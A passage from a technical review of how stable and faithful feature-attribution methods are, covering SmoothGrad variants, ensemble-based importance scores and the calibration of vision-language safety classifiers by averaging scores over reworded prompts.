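A larger problem is deciding what it means for a feature to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common approaches: substituting a fixed baseline, substituting values from other inputs, and using the model's average prediction given the features that remain. If half of all messages contain both "free" and a link, and the other half contain neither, the three approaches give the same message different Shapley values.

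| What replaces a missing feature | "free" | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline, the empty message | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Its value in a randomly chosen message | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| The average prediction given the other features | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sampling more orders makes each row more precise but doesn't bring the rows closer together. The first two rows also rely on the filter's score for a message that has "free" but no link, and no such message occurs in this data. A real model's output on such an input may be arbitrary, and averaging over thousands of unrealistic inputs only summarises that arbitrary behaviour precisely. The third row avoids unrealistic inputs, but it would give the link credit even if the filter ignored links, because the presence of a link implies that "free" is also present.

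Families of attribution methods differ in similar choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, but the rest would remain even with unlimited computation.

### Experiments on stability

Gan and colleagues' method, MeTFA, replaces SmoothGrad's mean with an estimate close to the median. For each pixel, it sorts the scores from N noisy copies, computes a confidence interval for their median, and averages only the scores inside the interval. Each score has an even chance of exceeding the median, so the interval can be computed from the binomial distribution without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' own distribution.

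The MeTFA paper measured how much attributions varied on 100 images when the input contained random noise. For RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the model's output, MeTFA cut the average standard deviation from 0.116 to about 0.05. For the gradients of a ResNet-50 network, MeTFA with 50 noisy copies cut the standard deviation to 26% of the raw gradient's. Most of that reduction comes from averaging rather than from the median, since the paper's comparison implies about 28% for SmoothGrad, which averages the copies. If the copies' errors had been independent, SmoothGrad would have reached about 14%. Part of the remaining variation is shared by every copy, because all of them are made from the same noisy image.

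The median also estimates a different quantity from the mean. If a pixel scores 1 on 40% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, the mean converges to 0.4 and the median to 0. A pixel that matters only in a minority of copies can therefore disappear from a MeTFA map.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an attribution should change when the model starts to reach its answer in a different way. They measured the change in the attribution relative to the change in the input, and also relative to the change in the model's internal representation or output. They tested six attribution methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, with 50 small perturbations of each of 100 cases. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7%, but no method was completely stable. The lead is modest, and these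 tables of personal data are much simpler than photographs.

A result like this can reverse depending on whether changes are measured in absolute terms or relative to the size of the attributions. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. On a ResNet-101 network, the largest change in the attributions under small perturbations was 0.139 for SmoothGrad and 0.687 for integrated gradients. Relative to the size of the attributions, SmoothGrad was less stable, at 102 compared with 30 for integrated gradients. Averaging positive and negative gradients shrinks the attributions, which makes their absolute changes smaller even if their pattern changes just as much.

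Their own method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients, uses no noisy copies. At each step of the path, it divides the change in the model's output among the pixels. The shares are nearly equal unless some squared gradients are much larger than others. Its largest change on the same network was about 8,000 times smaller than that of integrated gradients. In relative terms, which give a fairer comparison, it was about 28 times smaller, still a large improvement.

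Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) ran into the same problem in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each neuron among the inputs that contributed. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the attributions of two separate sets of altered copies and measured the distance between the averages. With 50 noisy copies per set on ResNet-50, the distance was 546 times larger for squared gradients than for one version of LRP. After they scaled all the attributions to the same length, it was 2.6 times larger, and for another version of LRP only 1.1 times.

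Comparing the average attributions from two separate, equal-sized sets of perturbed copies is easy and takes little computation. For a single pixel, a quarter of the expected squared difference between the two averages is the Monte Carlo variance of the average over all the copies. Binder and colleagues prove that Monte Carlo error falls in proportion to 1/√m for m copies. The comparison shows whether the average has settled, but the two averages can also agree when the method has settled on the wrong pixels.

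### Experiments on faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses. The original SmoothGrad paper had no way to measure it and judged the maps by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. Two later papers changed researchers' expectations. According to Gan and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) gradually randomised a network's weights and found that many attribution methods still highlighted the edges of objects. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in a study of the infidelity and sensitivity of explanations, argued theoretically that an extension of SmoothGrad could improve faithfulness as well as stability.

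The randomisation test makes some kinds of stability look suspicious. Binder and colleagues show that their error bound for one form of LRP doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights, and they use this to explain why LRP maps change little when someone randomises those weights. They regard the property as robustness, but an auditor would worry about an explanation that barely changes when the model loses what it has learned.

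More recent work usually measures faithfulness by editing images. An insertion test reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. Gan and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, and tested three attribution methods on 1,000 images, with and without MeTFA.

| Method | Original image, without MeTFA | Original image, with MeTFA | Noisy images, without MeTFA | Noisy images, with MeTFA |
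|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

For ScoreCAM and RISE, smoothing made the explanation of the original image slightly worse and the explanation of its noisy neighbours much better. One would expect this if smoothing shifts the target of the explanation from the original image to its neighbours. Gan and colleagues suggest that the unsmoothed maps score higher on the original because they pick up fragile features. But if the model used those features to make its decision, a faithful explanation should include them.

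SmoothGrad's ranking in Myana and colleagues' experiments depends heavily on the test. It had the lowest insertion score of the six methods on all six ImageNet networks, for example 0.183 on ResNet-101 against 0.395 for integrated gradients. But it ranked second on five of the six networks for how well the highlighted area overlapped the object. The comparison doesn't include an unsmoothed gradient, so it can't show whether averaging caused the low insertion scores.

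A map's overlap with the object is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model may rely on the surroundings. Gan and colleagues give the example of a street-scene model that needs the bicycle to recognise its rider. A map that highlighted only the rider would look tidier but be less accurate, because it would omit the bicycle that the model uses.

Tests with a known answer avoid some of this. FunnyBirds is a set of synthetic bird images in which researchers can remove individual parts, such as the beak, and see how the model's output changes. On it, Myana and colleagues' method led by 3.4% on completeness and 2.1% on contrastivity, and was within 1.5% of the best competitor on correctness. Those margins are much smaller than the gains in stability. Myana and colleagues warn that lower noise and better stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

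### Choosing the noise scale

In the sine example, the average gradient at 0 depends on the noise as follows.

| Noise, s | Slow wave kept | Ripple kept | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 60.7% | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 13.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 92.3% | 0.03% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 60.7% | 0% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0% | 0.14 |

By s = 0.4 the ripple has gone and the slow wave is mostly intact. More noise than that smooths away the behaviour the explanation is supposed to describe. Real networks seldom have such a clear gap between the frequencies to remove and those to keep, so there may be no obviously right value of s.

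The original paper recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. It based these values on visual inspection of maps, and noted that the best noise level varies from image to image. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against picking whichever setting produces the expected picture. They show that SmoothGrad with squared gradients can give visibly different maps of one image at different noise levels, and prove that these maps can contradict each other.

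They propose choosing the noise level s automatically, by maximising the average squared gradient multiplied by s^(5/2). The rule relies on their formula for squared gradients, and in the sine example the product keeps growing with s, so it has no maximum. On ImageNet the rule gave a deletion score of 0.187, worse than the 0.157 from a fixed noise level of 10%. Averaging over the whole range of noise levels gave 0.169. Either rule makes results easier to reproduce, but neither determines which changes in the input an explanation should ignore.

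It is better to choose s according to what the explanation is meant to describe. If the explanation should not depend on a camera's sensor noise, the size of that noise is a natural choice for s, and one can set it before seeing any maps. Someone who wants to explain the decision on the exact image should use little or no noise.

The valid range of pixel values sets another limit. A black pixel has a value of 0, so half of its noisy copies fall below the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that nearly every SmoothGrad map contains noise from such out-of-range samples, in a proportion of up to 12.6%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range, clipping the values back into range brightens a black pixel by an average of 6% of that range, and the averaged gradient is no longer exactly the gradient of the smoothed model.

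Over-smoothing often shows in the model's outputs before it shows in the map. The smoothed model's score is the average of the model's predictions on the same noisy copies that supply the gradients. If the classifier gives the original image 0.9 for "dog" and the copies average 0.4, the map explains a smoothed model that no longer confidently classifies the image as a dog. Another sign is that stability scores keep improving while faithfulness declines. When Myana and colleagues raised the setting that evens out the weights in their method, measured noise kept falling, but faithfulness and overlap with the object peaked at an intermediate value. At the extreme, every pixel would get the same share, so the map would be very stable but wouldn't show which pixels matter.

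For text, the share of words replaced plays the role of the noise scale. Gan and colleagues replaced each word in 100 toxic comments with a synonym with probability one half, and used LEMNA, a sampling method, to explain a small recurrent network's classifications. MeTFA cut the standard deviation of the attributions from 0.180 to 0.089 and improved the faithfulness scores. Since LEMNA is random, some of the gain may come from reducing its ordinary Monte Carlo variance. Gan and colleagues also did not require the classification to stay the same after the replacements, so some of the combined attributions may explain the opposite classification.

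Synonym swaps keep every word in its place, so attributions can be averaged position by position. Freely rewording a prompt changes the number and order of the words, so a word in one version may have no counterpart in another. To average attributions over such rewordings, one first has to add them up within larger units that every version contains, such as the request itself or a stated condition.

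## Averaging explanations compared with explaining an averaged model

An evaluator who can train several models can compute importance scores for each model and average the scores, as *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) does with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. The evaluator can instead average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this with 60 pruned networks. Their average predicted how authentic people find an image better than any single network did, and the attribution maps describe that average.

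### When the order makes no difference

Averaging explanations and explaining an averaged model give the same result if the importance measure is linear in the model. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which is why SmoothGrad's average is also the gradient of a smoothed model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same holds for integrated gradients. It also holds for Shapley values of a model's output if every model uses the same rule for missing features.

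Taking absolute values or rescaling before averaging can break this equality, as absolute values did for noisy gradients. For example, the attributions (3, 0) and (0, 1) average to (1.5, 0.5), but if each is first rescaled to length 1, they average to (0.5, 0.5), and the first feature no longer has the larger attribution.

Averaging ranks is even riskier. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, LIME's top-ranked feature came eleventh under SHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values. The paper warns that an average of two such rankings "is not the consensus of anything".

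### Importance as a difference in risk

The order matters more for measures of how much a feature helps a model predict correctly. The main one that Paillard and colleagues study is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. Let R(f) be the risk of a predictor f, meaning its expected loss on new data. The importance of feature j is

R(f₋ⱼ) − R(f)

where f is the best possible predictor with all the features and f₋ⱼ is the best possible one without j. To estimate it, one trains a model with the feature and another without it, and subtracts their losses on test data. The target is therefore a fact about the data, and no particular model's behaviour enters into it.

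Trained models fall short of the best possible predictor, and the gap in risk is called excess risk. The error in the estimated importance is

(excess risk without j) − (excess risk with j)

plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Earlier theory assumed that the excess risks shrink faster than this, so that they hardly matter in large samples. Paillard and colleagues consider that unrealistic for flexible models. They cite a result that the prediction error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. Even at exactly that rate, halving the error with 20 features would take about four million times as much data. Real data often have a simpler underlying structure, which would help, but probably not enough to make the excess risk negligible.

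### How variance in predictions becomes bias in a score

Paillard and colleagues report that averaging the models lowers the bias of the importance scores, even though averaging identically trained models leaves the bias of their predictions unchanged and lowers only the variance. Both can be true because the bias of a score and the bias of a prediction are different quantities. A small example shows how they are connected.

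Suppose the correct prediction for some case is 10, and two models trained on different samples predict 8 and 12. Suppose also that the best possible prediction without the feature is 7, and that models trained without it predict 7. The feature's true importance for this case is 9, because losing it raises the best achievable squared error from 0 to 9.

Each full model has a squared error of 4, so each gives an importance of 9 − 4 = 5. The average importance is also 5. The averaged model predicts 10, has no error, and gives the correct importance of 9.

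The predictions erred in opposite directions, but squaring turned both errors into +4, and averaging can't cancel errors with the same sign. The two scores are identical, so someone who checked only their spread would find nothing wrong. In general, the variance of a model's predictions is part of its expected squared error, so it biases any score computed from that error by shifting the score's expected value.

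For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues prove that, apart from the 1/√n term,

error from explaining the average = (error from averaging the scores) × (r + (1 − r)/B)

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their predictions. The factor is the one by which averaging reduces the variance of predictions. With ten models it is 0.55 if r = 0.5, and 0.28 if r = 0.2. In the example the two errors are exactly opposite, so r = −1 and the factor is zero.

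The formula holds only if the squared biases with and without the feature are equal and so cancel, a condition the proof relies on but the proposition doesn't state. Excess risk under squared error is the squared bias of the predictions plus their variance, and averaging the models shrinks only the variance. If the squared biases differ, explaining the averaged model can be worse than averaging the scores. Suppose the difference in squared bias raises the importance by 3 and the difference in variance lowers it by 4. Averaging the scores leaves an error of −1. If averaging the models multiplies the variance difference by 0.28, explaining the averaged model leaves an error of 3 − 1.12 = +1.88, because the variance term now offsets less of the bias term.

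Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged model's excess risk is no higher than the average excess risk of its members. But importance is a difference between two risks, and lowering both can still move the difference away from its true value. The case for averaging the models therefore depends on experiments as well as on the proof.

### The experiments

Paillard and colleagues' main test uses Friedman 1, an artificial data set in which the outcome depends on five features through a known formula. They added 15 irrelevant features and as much noise as signal. They trained ensembles of small neural networks and of decision trees on resampled data, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They used estimates from 100,000 cases as the true importances.

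Explaining the averaged model gave a lower mean squared error for both types of model and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. This was true for LOCO and SAGE, a measure that uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in loss among the features. The advantage was larger when the members were trained on different samples than when they differed only in the randomness of the training algorithm.

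For the neural networks, Paillard and colleagues also split the error into squared bias and variance over 100 fresh draws of the data. Averaging the scores could lower the variance more, but it left a large bias. Explaining the averaged model removed much of that bias and had the lower total error. This matches the two-number example, although the data were chosen to suit the theory. Both types of model can learn Friedman 1 almost perfectly from enough clean data, so the systematic errors that the proof ignores should be small.

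The advantage nearly disappears for measures that use one model twice. Conditional feature importance replaces a feature's value with another that is plausible given the remaining features, and records how much the loss rises. Write X for the original input, X′ for the altered one and Y for the outcome. With squared error, the score is

E[(Y − f(X′))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

If X′ has the same distribution as X, then f(X′)² and f(X)² have the same average and cancel. This leaves 2E[Y(f(X) − f(X′))], which is linear in f, so the order of averaging makes no difference. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the cases, behaves similarly if the shuffled inputs are still realistic. In the experiments, averaging the models made their predictions much more accurate but barely improved either measure.

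Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept the 50 proteins most strongly associated with the outcome and trained ten models on resampled data. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Explaining the averaged model and averaging the individual models' importance scores both identified known markers such as leptin. Explaining the averaged model also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins involved in insulin signalling. When they averaged the scores instead, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

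No one knows the true importances in the Biobank data, so this result shows only that the averaged model's ranking is biologically plausible. The members also had deliberately varied settings, including some very high learning rates, and poor members would make averaging the models look better. A more convincing test used breast cancer data with ten genes already linked to cancer subtypes and 40 whose values had been shuffled among patients. The averaged model's ranking recovered the ten linked genes sooner.

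The paper's experiments cover only tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row. A pixel shows different things in different photographs, so it has no population-wide importance to estimate. Paillard and colleagues also leave gradient attributions out of their main theory because these have no such target. The bias they remove therefore doesn't exist for a saliency map. Averaging the models before taking gradients would give the same map as averaging afterwards.

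### Selective ensembles and RoSHAP

Other methods aim for stable attributions without estimating a true importance. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) retrained networks with different random seeds, or with one training case left out. The researchers proved that two networks can give every input the same label and still have almost completely different gradients. Networks they trained with different seeds on a German credit data set shared little more than one of their five most important features on average.

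A selective ensemble takes a vote among its models and gives an answer only if the top class's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. At the 5% level, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. An ensemble of ten models choosing between two classes answers if at least nine agree. When each ensemble had ten models trained from different seeds, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers on any of the seven data sets. They abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in six of the data sets and on 29% in the German credit data.

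To explain predictions, Black and colleagues averaged the members' gradients for the majority class, which roughly doubled agreement on their key measures. Where abstentions were common, they raised agreement further, but partly by removing the least stable cases from the comparison. Their guarantee concerns the answer that most retrained models would give. It limits variance across training runs but not bias, since that answer may be wrong.

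Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit a model on bootstrap samples and add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the cases left out of each sample. They then score the feature by

(1 − P₀) × m²/s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. One with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 49. RoSHAP is therefore a rule for choosing dependable features, and it doesn't estimate the average SHAP value.

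In a simulation with ten real signals among 1,000 features, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or ten. A single SHAP run gave the strongest signal a score of zero. This is good evidence for refitting, but Xiang and colleagues don't compare RoSHAP with a plain average over the same refits, so it is unclear how much its formula improves on averaging. They study randomness in the data and leave randomness in the training algorithm to future work.

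### When the model can't be retrained

Smoothing over inputs does little to reduce disagreement between explanations from different training runs. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained networks that differed only in their random seed. On a home-loan data set, they measured how often two networks' explanations for an applicant had the same top five features with the same signs. The explanations almost never matched with plain gradients, and matched for 6% of applicants with SmoothGrad. Averaging four networks raised the SmoothGrad figure to 25%.

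Someone with the model's weights can do somewhat better. Ley and colleagues replaced each network with an average of 20 copies with noise added to some of their weights, without retraining. Agreement between networks on the top five features rose from about 0.62 to 0.74, at nearly constant accuracy. With more noise, agreement could keep rising while accuracy fell, so agreement alone is a poor guide to how much noise to add.

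| Method | What differs between members | What it combines | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paillard and colleagues | Training sample or algorithm's randomness | Predictions | Yes |
| Selective ensembles | Random seed or one training case | Votes and gradients | Yes |
| RoSHAP | Training sample | SHAP totals | Yes |
| Weight noise | Small changes to trained weights | Predictions | No |
| SmoothGrad | Noise in the input | Gradients | No |

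The advice to average before computing a loss does carry over to a fixed model. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much the conversation history helps a safety classifier match human labels, and compares the classifier's squared error with and without the history under many rewordings of the prompt. The scores vary across rewordings with variance 0.04 with the history and 0.02 without it. If the auditor computes the importance separately for each wording and then averages, the result will be too low by 0.02, however many wordings are used. Averaging the classifier's scores over 20 independent wordings before computing the squared error reduces that shortfall to 0.001.

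These errors are relative to a classifier that averages over all rewordings. If the real system uses one random wording per message, its users face the extra squared error, and averaging the separate importances gives the right answer for them. If the system averages over altered inputs, the explanation should be of the averaged model. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) is designed for one such case, in which a single base model is run on many random subsets of the input, and it avoids rerunning the whole ensemble for each explanation.

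Paillard and colleagues' larger gain requires retraining. LOCO needs a second model trained without the feature. SAGE works on a fixed model, but its improvement came from averaging several trained models, and here there is only one. An auditor may not want that gain anyway, because an ensemble of retrained models can describe the data well but misrepresent the deployed model. When Xiang and colleagues refitted an image classifier on 50 bootstrap samples, the strongest evidence for "ship" in one photograph was the water in one refit and the ship's body in another. The combined map mainly highlighted the ship. If the deployed model relies on the water, the combined map hides the flaw the auditor needs to find.

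## Averaging safety classifier scores over reworded prompts

Averaging a safety classifier's scores over reworded prompts requires no retraining or labelled data, only extra calls to the model. Weng and colleagues, whose 15 wordings were an earlier example, tested it on two benchmarks with seven open vision-language models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, giving 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The models judged 2,037 images from UnsafeBench, 38% of them unsafe, and 4,031 image-question pairs from HoliSafe-Bench, 43% of them unsafe.

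### The score and how to grade it

All 15 prompts required the model to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. Five allowed nothing more, five allowed a short explanation afterwards, and five allowed a formatted continuation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible first token, and Weng and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of U and S to sum to one. If U has a probability of 0.6 and S has 0.2, the unsafe score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

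The average standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.30 given earlier are for this score. Differences between prompts of the same type made up 87% of the variance across prompts, so the permitted format mattered much less than the wording. Inputs with unstable scores were also harder to classify. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, single prompts gave the wrong verdict 46% of the time on the least stable tenth of the images and 17% of the time on the most stable tenth. For Llama-3.2-11B on HoliSafe-Bench, even the most stable tenth had an error rate of 40%. Averaging can do little about errors shared across prompts.

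Weng and colleagues graded the scores mainly by negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE). NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the inputs. An input scored 0.99 has an NLL of 0.01 if it is unsafe and 4.6 if it is safe, while an input scored 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693 either way. ECE groups inputs with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its inputs that are unsafe. If a group's scores average 0.95 and 70% of its inputs are unsafe, the gap is 0.25. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

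### What the mean improved

The 15-prompt mean had a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to choose that prompt. It had a lower ECE in 10 of the 14. Averaged over all the combinations, NLL fell from 1.536 for the median prompt to 0.684 for the 15-prompt mean, and ECE fell from 0.252 to 0.136.

Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the mean's NLL is no higher than the 15 prompts' average NLL of about 1.59. The mean's wins over the best prompt and its lower ECE are empirical findings.

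A second inequality helps explain why the gain was so large. An average of 15 scores is at least one fifteenth of the largest score. On any input, the loss of the mean score therefore exceeds the loss of the best prompt for that input by at most ln 15, or 2.7. Suppose 14 prompts give an unsafe image a score of 0.0001 and one gives it 0.5. The prompts' losses average 8.6, but the mean score is 0.033, which has a loss of 3.4. One prompt with a much higher score is enough to prevent the worst penalties, although the mean score still wrongly classifies the image as safe.

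The mean looks much less impressive when compared with a constant score. Weng and colleagues gave every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training set. On UnsafeBench, this constant has an NLL of 0.666, compared with an average of 0.624 for the mean. On HoliSafe-Bench, the constant has an NLL of 0.685, and the mean averages 0.743. The mean beat the constant for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench. The median prompt did worse than a constant score of 0.5 in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

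A constant score is useless as a filter because it is the same for every input. AUROC is the usual measure of how well scores separate unsafe inputs from safe ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is 0.5 for a constant and averages 0.731 for the 15-prompt mean, compared with 0.722 for the median prompt. Averaging therefore mainly made the scores less extreme and did little to improve the models' ranking of the inputs.

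### How much of the gain is a correction of overconfidence

A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its scores imply. For the median prompt, average confidence in the chosen label exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 had the highest average confidence, 99.1% on UnsafeBench, where its accuracy was 74.9%.

Averaging can correct this without changing the verdicts. Suppose that seven of ten images are unsafe, and that every image scores 0.99 under wording A and 0.30 under wording B, for an average of 0.645. With a threshold of 0.5, wording A and the average both classify all ten images as unsafe, so both are wrong about the same three, but the average has a much lower log loss.

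| Score used for all ten images | NLL |
|---|---|
| Wording A, 0.99 | 1.389 |
| Wording B, 0.30 | 0.950 |
| A or B, chosen at random | 1.169 |
| Average of the log-odds, 0.867 | 0.705 |
| Average of the probabilities, 0.645 | 0.618 |
| True share of unsafe images, 0.70 | 0.611 |

The fourth row lets us separate bias from variance. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the bias-variance split that applies to log loss. It measures variance around a central prediction, which with two classes is the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), converted back into a probability, rather than the average probability. The paper proves that averaging either log-odds or probabilities reduces variance. Averaging log-odds leaves bias unchanged, but averaging probabilities can increase or decrease it.

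In the example, someone who picks a wording at random has an expected NLL of 1.169. Averaging the log-odds removes the variance of 0.464. Averaging the probabilities removes the same variance and also cuts the bias from 0.094 to 0.007. Someone who always uses wording A has no variance to remove, so when averaging the probabilities lowers their NLL from 1.389 to 0.618, the whole improvement is a reduction in bias. If 99% of such images were unsafe, wording A would be perfectly calibrated, and averaging the probabilities would raise the NLL from 0.056 to 0.444.

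The comparison with the best single prompt is of this second kind, because the prompt is fixed, the mean uses the whole pool, and the models' first-token probabilities involve no sampling. The mean wins in 13 of 14 combinations, and in those it therefore reduces bias, measured against the correct labels.

Two further results from Weng and colleagues point to overconfidence as the main bias. They compared 13 ways to aggregate the 15 scores without labels. The plain mean had the lowest NLL in 12 of the 14 combinations, while the average of the log-odds ranked near the bottom, at 9.8 on average. Both methods remove all the variance across the pool, so they differ only in bias. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from retrained image classifiers lowered bias as well as variance.

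The other result comes from temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence directly. It divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature, fitted on labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as text moderators and found all six overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. A temperature of 2.7 would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.85, and a temperature of 9.0 would turn it into 0.62. Scaling reduced the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no verdicts, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5.

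Weng and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which fits a single number, to the prompt with the lowest NLL on the training images. This cut the prompt's average NLL over the 14 combinations from 1.194 to about 0.696, close to the 0.684 that the uncalibrated mean achieved with 14 extra prompts. Correcting overconfidence alone could therefore account for most of the mean's advantage over that prompt, though the two methods may not fix exactly the same errors.

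### One calibrated prompt or a calibrated mean

The fairest comparison is between a calibrated single prompt and the calibrated 15-prompt mean. Weng and colleagues used the 8,109 labelled training images from UnsafeBench to choose the single prompt and its calibration method together, from 60 possible pairs, and to choose a calibration method for the mean. They then tested both on each benchmark without further fitting. The table gives the NLL averaged over the seven models.

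| Score | Calls per input | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median single prompt | 1 | 1.319 | 1.753 |
| Uncalibrated mean | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Constant, 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| One prompt, chosen and calibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Calibrated mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On UnsafeBench, where the labels came from, the single prompt did better than the mean for all seven models. Neither scorer varies with the choice of wording any longer, so this is again a difference in bias. Some wordings get better information from a model than others, and the mean combines the best one with 14 that are mostly worse.

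On HoliSafe-Bench, the calibrated mean beat the chosen prompt for six of the seven models, perhaps because the prompt's advantage was partly specific to UnsafeBench, while the mean depends less on any one wording. That would be a reduction in variance across data sets rather than across wordings, but estimating it would take several data sets, so one change of benchmark can't establish it. About half of the overall margin comes from Gemma 3, and the confidence intervals show a clear advantage for the mean in four of the seven models.

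After calibration, the single prompt scores 0.613 and the mean over reworded prompts scores 0.609, averaged across both benchmarks. The mean's advantage was very large before calibration and almost disappears after it, which is further evidence that averaging helped mostly by correcting overconfidence.

Choosing the prompt and its calibration separately can select a very poor prompt. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3, the prompt with the lowest uncalibrated NLL ranked inputs worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training images. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 59% of the images, compared with 31% for a typical prompt, but only 29% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 71% for the typical prompt. When every prompt is badly overconfident, the least confident one can have the lowest NLL even if it makes more errors.

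### Thresholds on new data

A content filter usually blocks everything that scores above a threshold, which its operator sets to keep false alarms rare. Weng and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of the safe training images in UnsafeBench would exceed it. With uncalibrated scores, 5% to 6% of safe UnsafeBench test images exceeded the thresholds, but 16% to 17% of safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench did. The 15-prompt mean would wrongly block 174 of every 1,000 safe HoliSafe-Bench inputs, instead of the intended maximum of 50. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 27% across individual models.

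Calibration didn't help. On HoliSafe-Bench, the calibrated single prompt had a false-alarm rate of 19.5%, and the calibrated mean had 17.4%, the same as the uncalibrated mean. The two means must match because calibration raises or lowers scores without changing their order, so every verdict stays the same if the threshold moves with the scores.

The threshold is set so that 5% of safe inputs score above it, and safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench tended to score higher. All 15 prompts are applied to the same inputs, so averaging removes differences between prompts but not a shift they share. Resetting the threshold on safe inputs from the deployment setting corrects for that shift. With 400 such inputs, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

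Averaging didn't make the filter much better at catching unsafe images either. With the 5% target, the mean caught 29.7% of them on UnsafeBench, and a single prompt chosen for that target caught 30.7%. Both benchmarks contain far more unsafe material than most platforms would see, so Weng and colleagues reweighted their results as if only 5% of inputs were unsafe. The mean still had a clearly lower NLL than the prompt chosen on training NLL in 12 of the 14 combinations, but its ECE was clearly worse in four.

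### Other tests of prompt averaging

Averaging has also improved calibration outside content moderation. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They reworded each instruction, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and averaged the model's confidence over the versions. The robot still acted on the original instruction. Averaging lowered calibration error consistently across models and tasks in simulation. The baseline is one fixed instruction, so the improvement is again a reduction in bias, although Zollo and Zemel suggest that averaging cancels noise from the choice of words. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers over more varied paraphrases improved a language model's calibration without lowering its accuracy, whereas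 raising the sampling temperature improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

Averaging worked less well in a test with guard models, which check other models' responses. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When the target was the mean of the paraphrases' scores, verdicts flipped less often, but the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1%. A target that leaned towards the less safe scores when a few paraphrases looked unusually safe raised accuracy by 2% to 3%. The study used the mean as a training target, so it doesn't contradict Weng and colleagues, but it does show that models can become more consistent by adopting the same bias across paraphrases.

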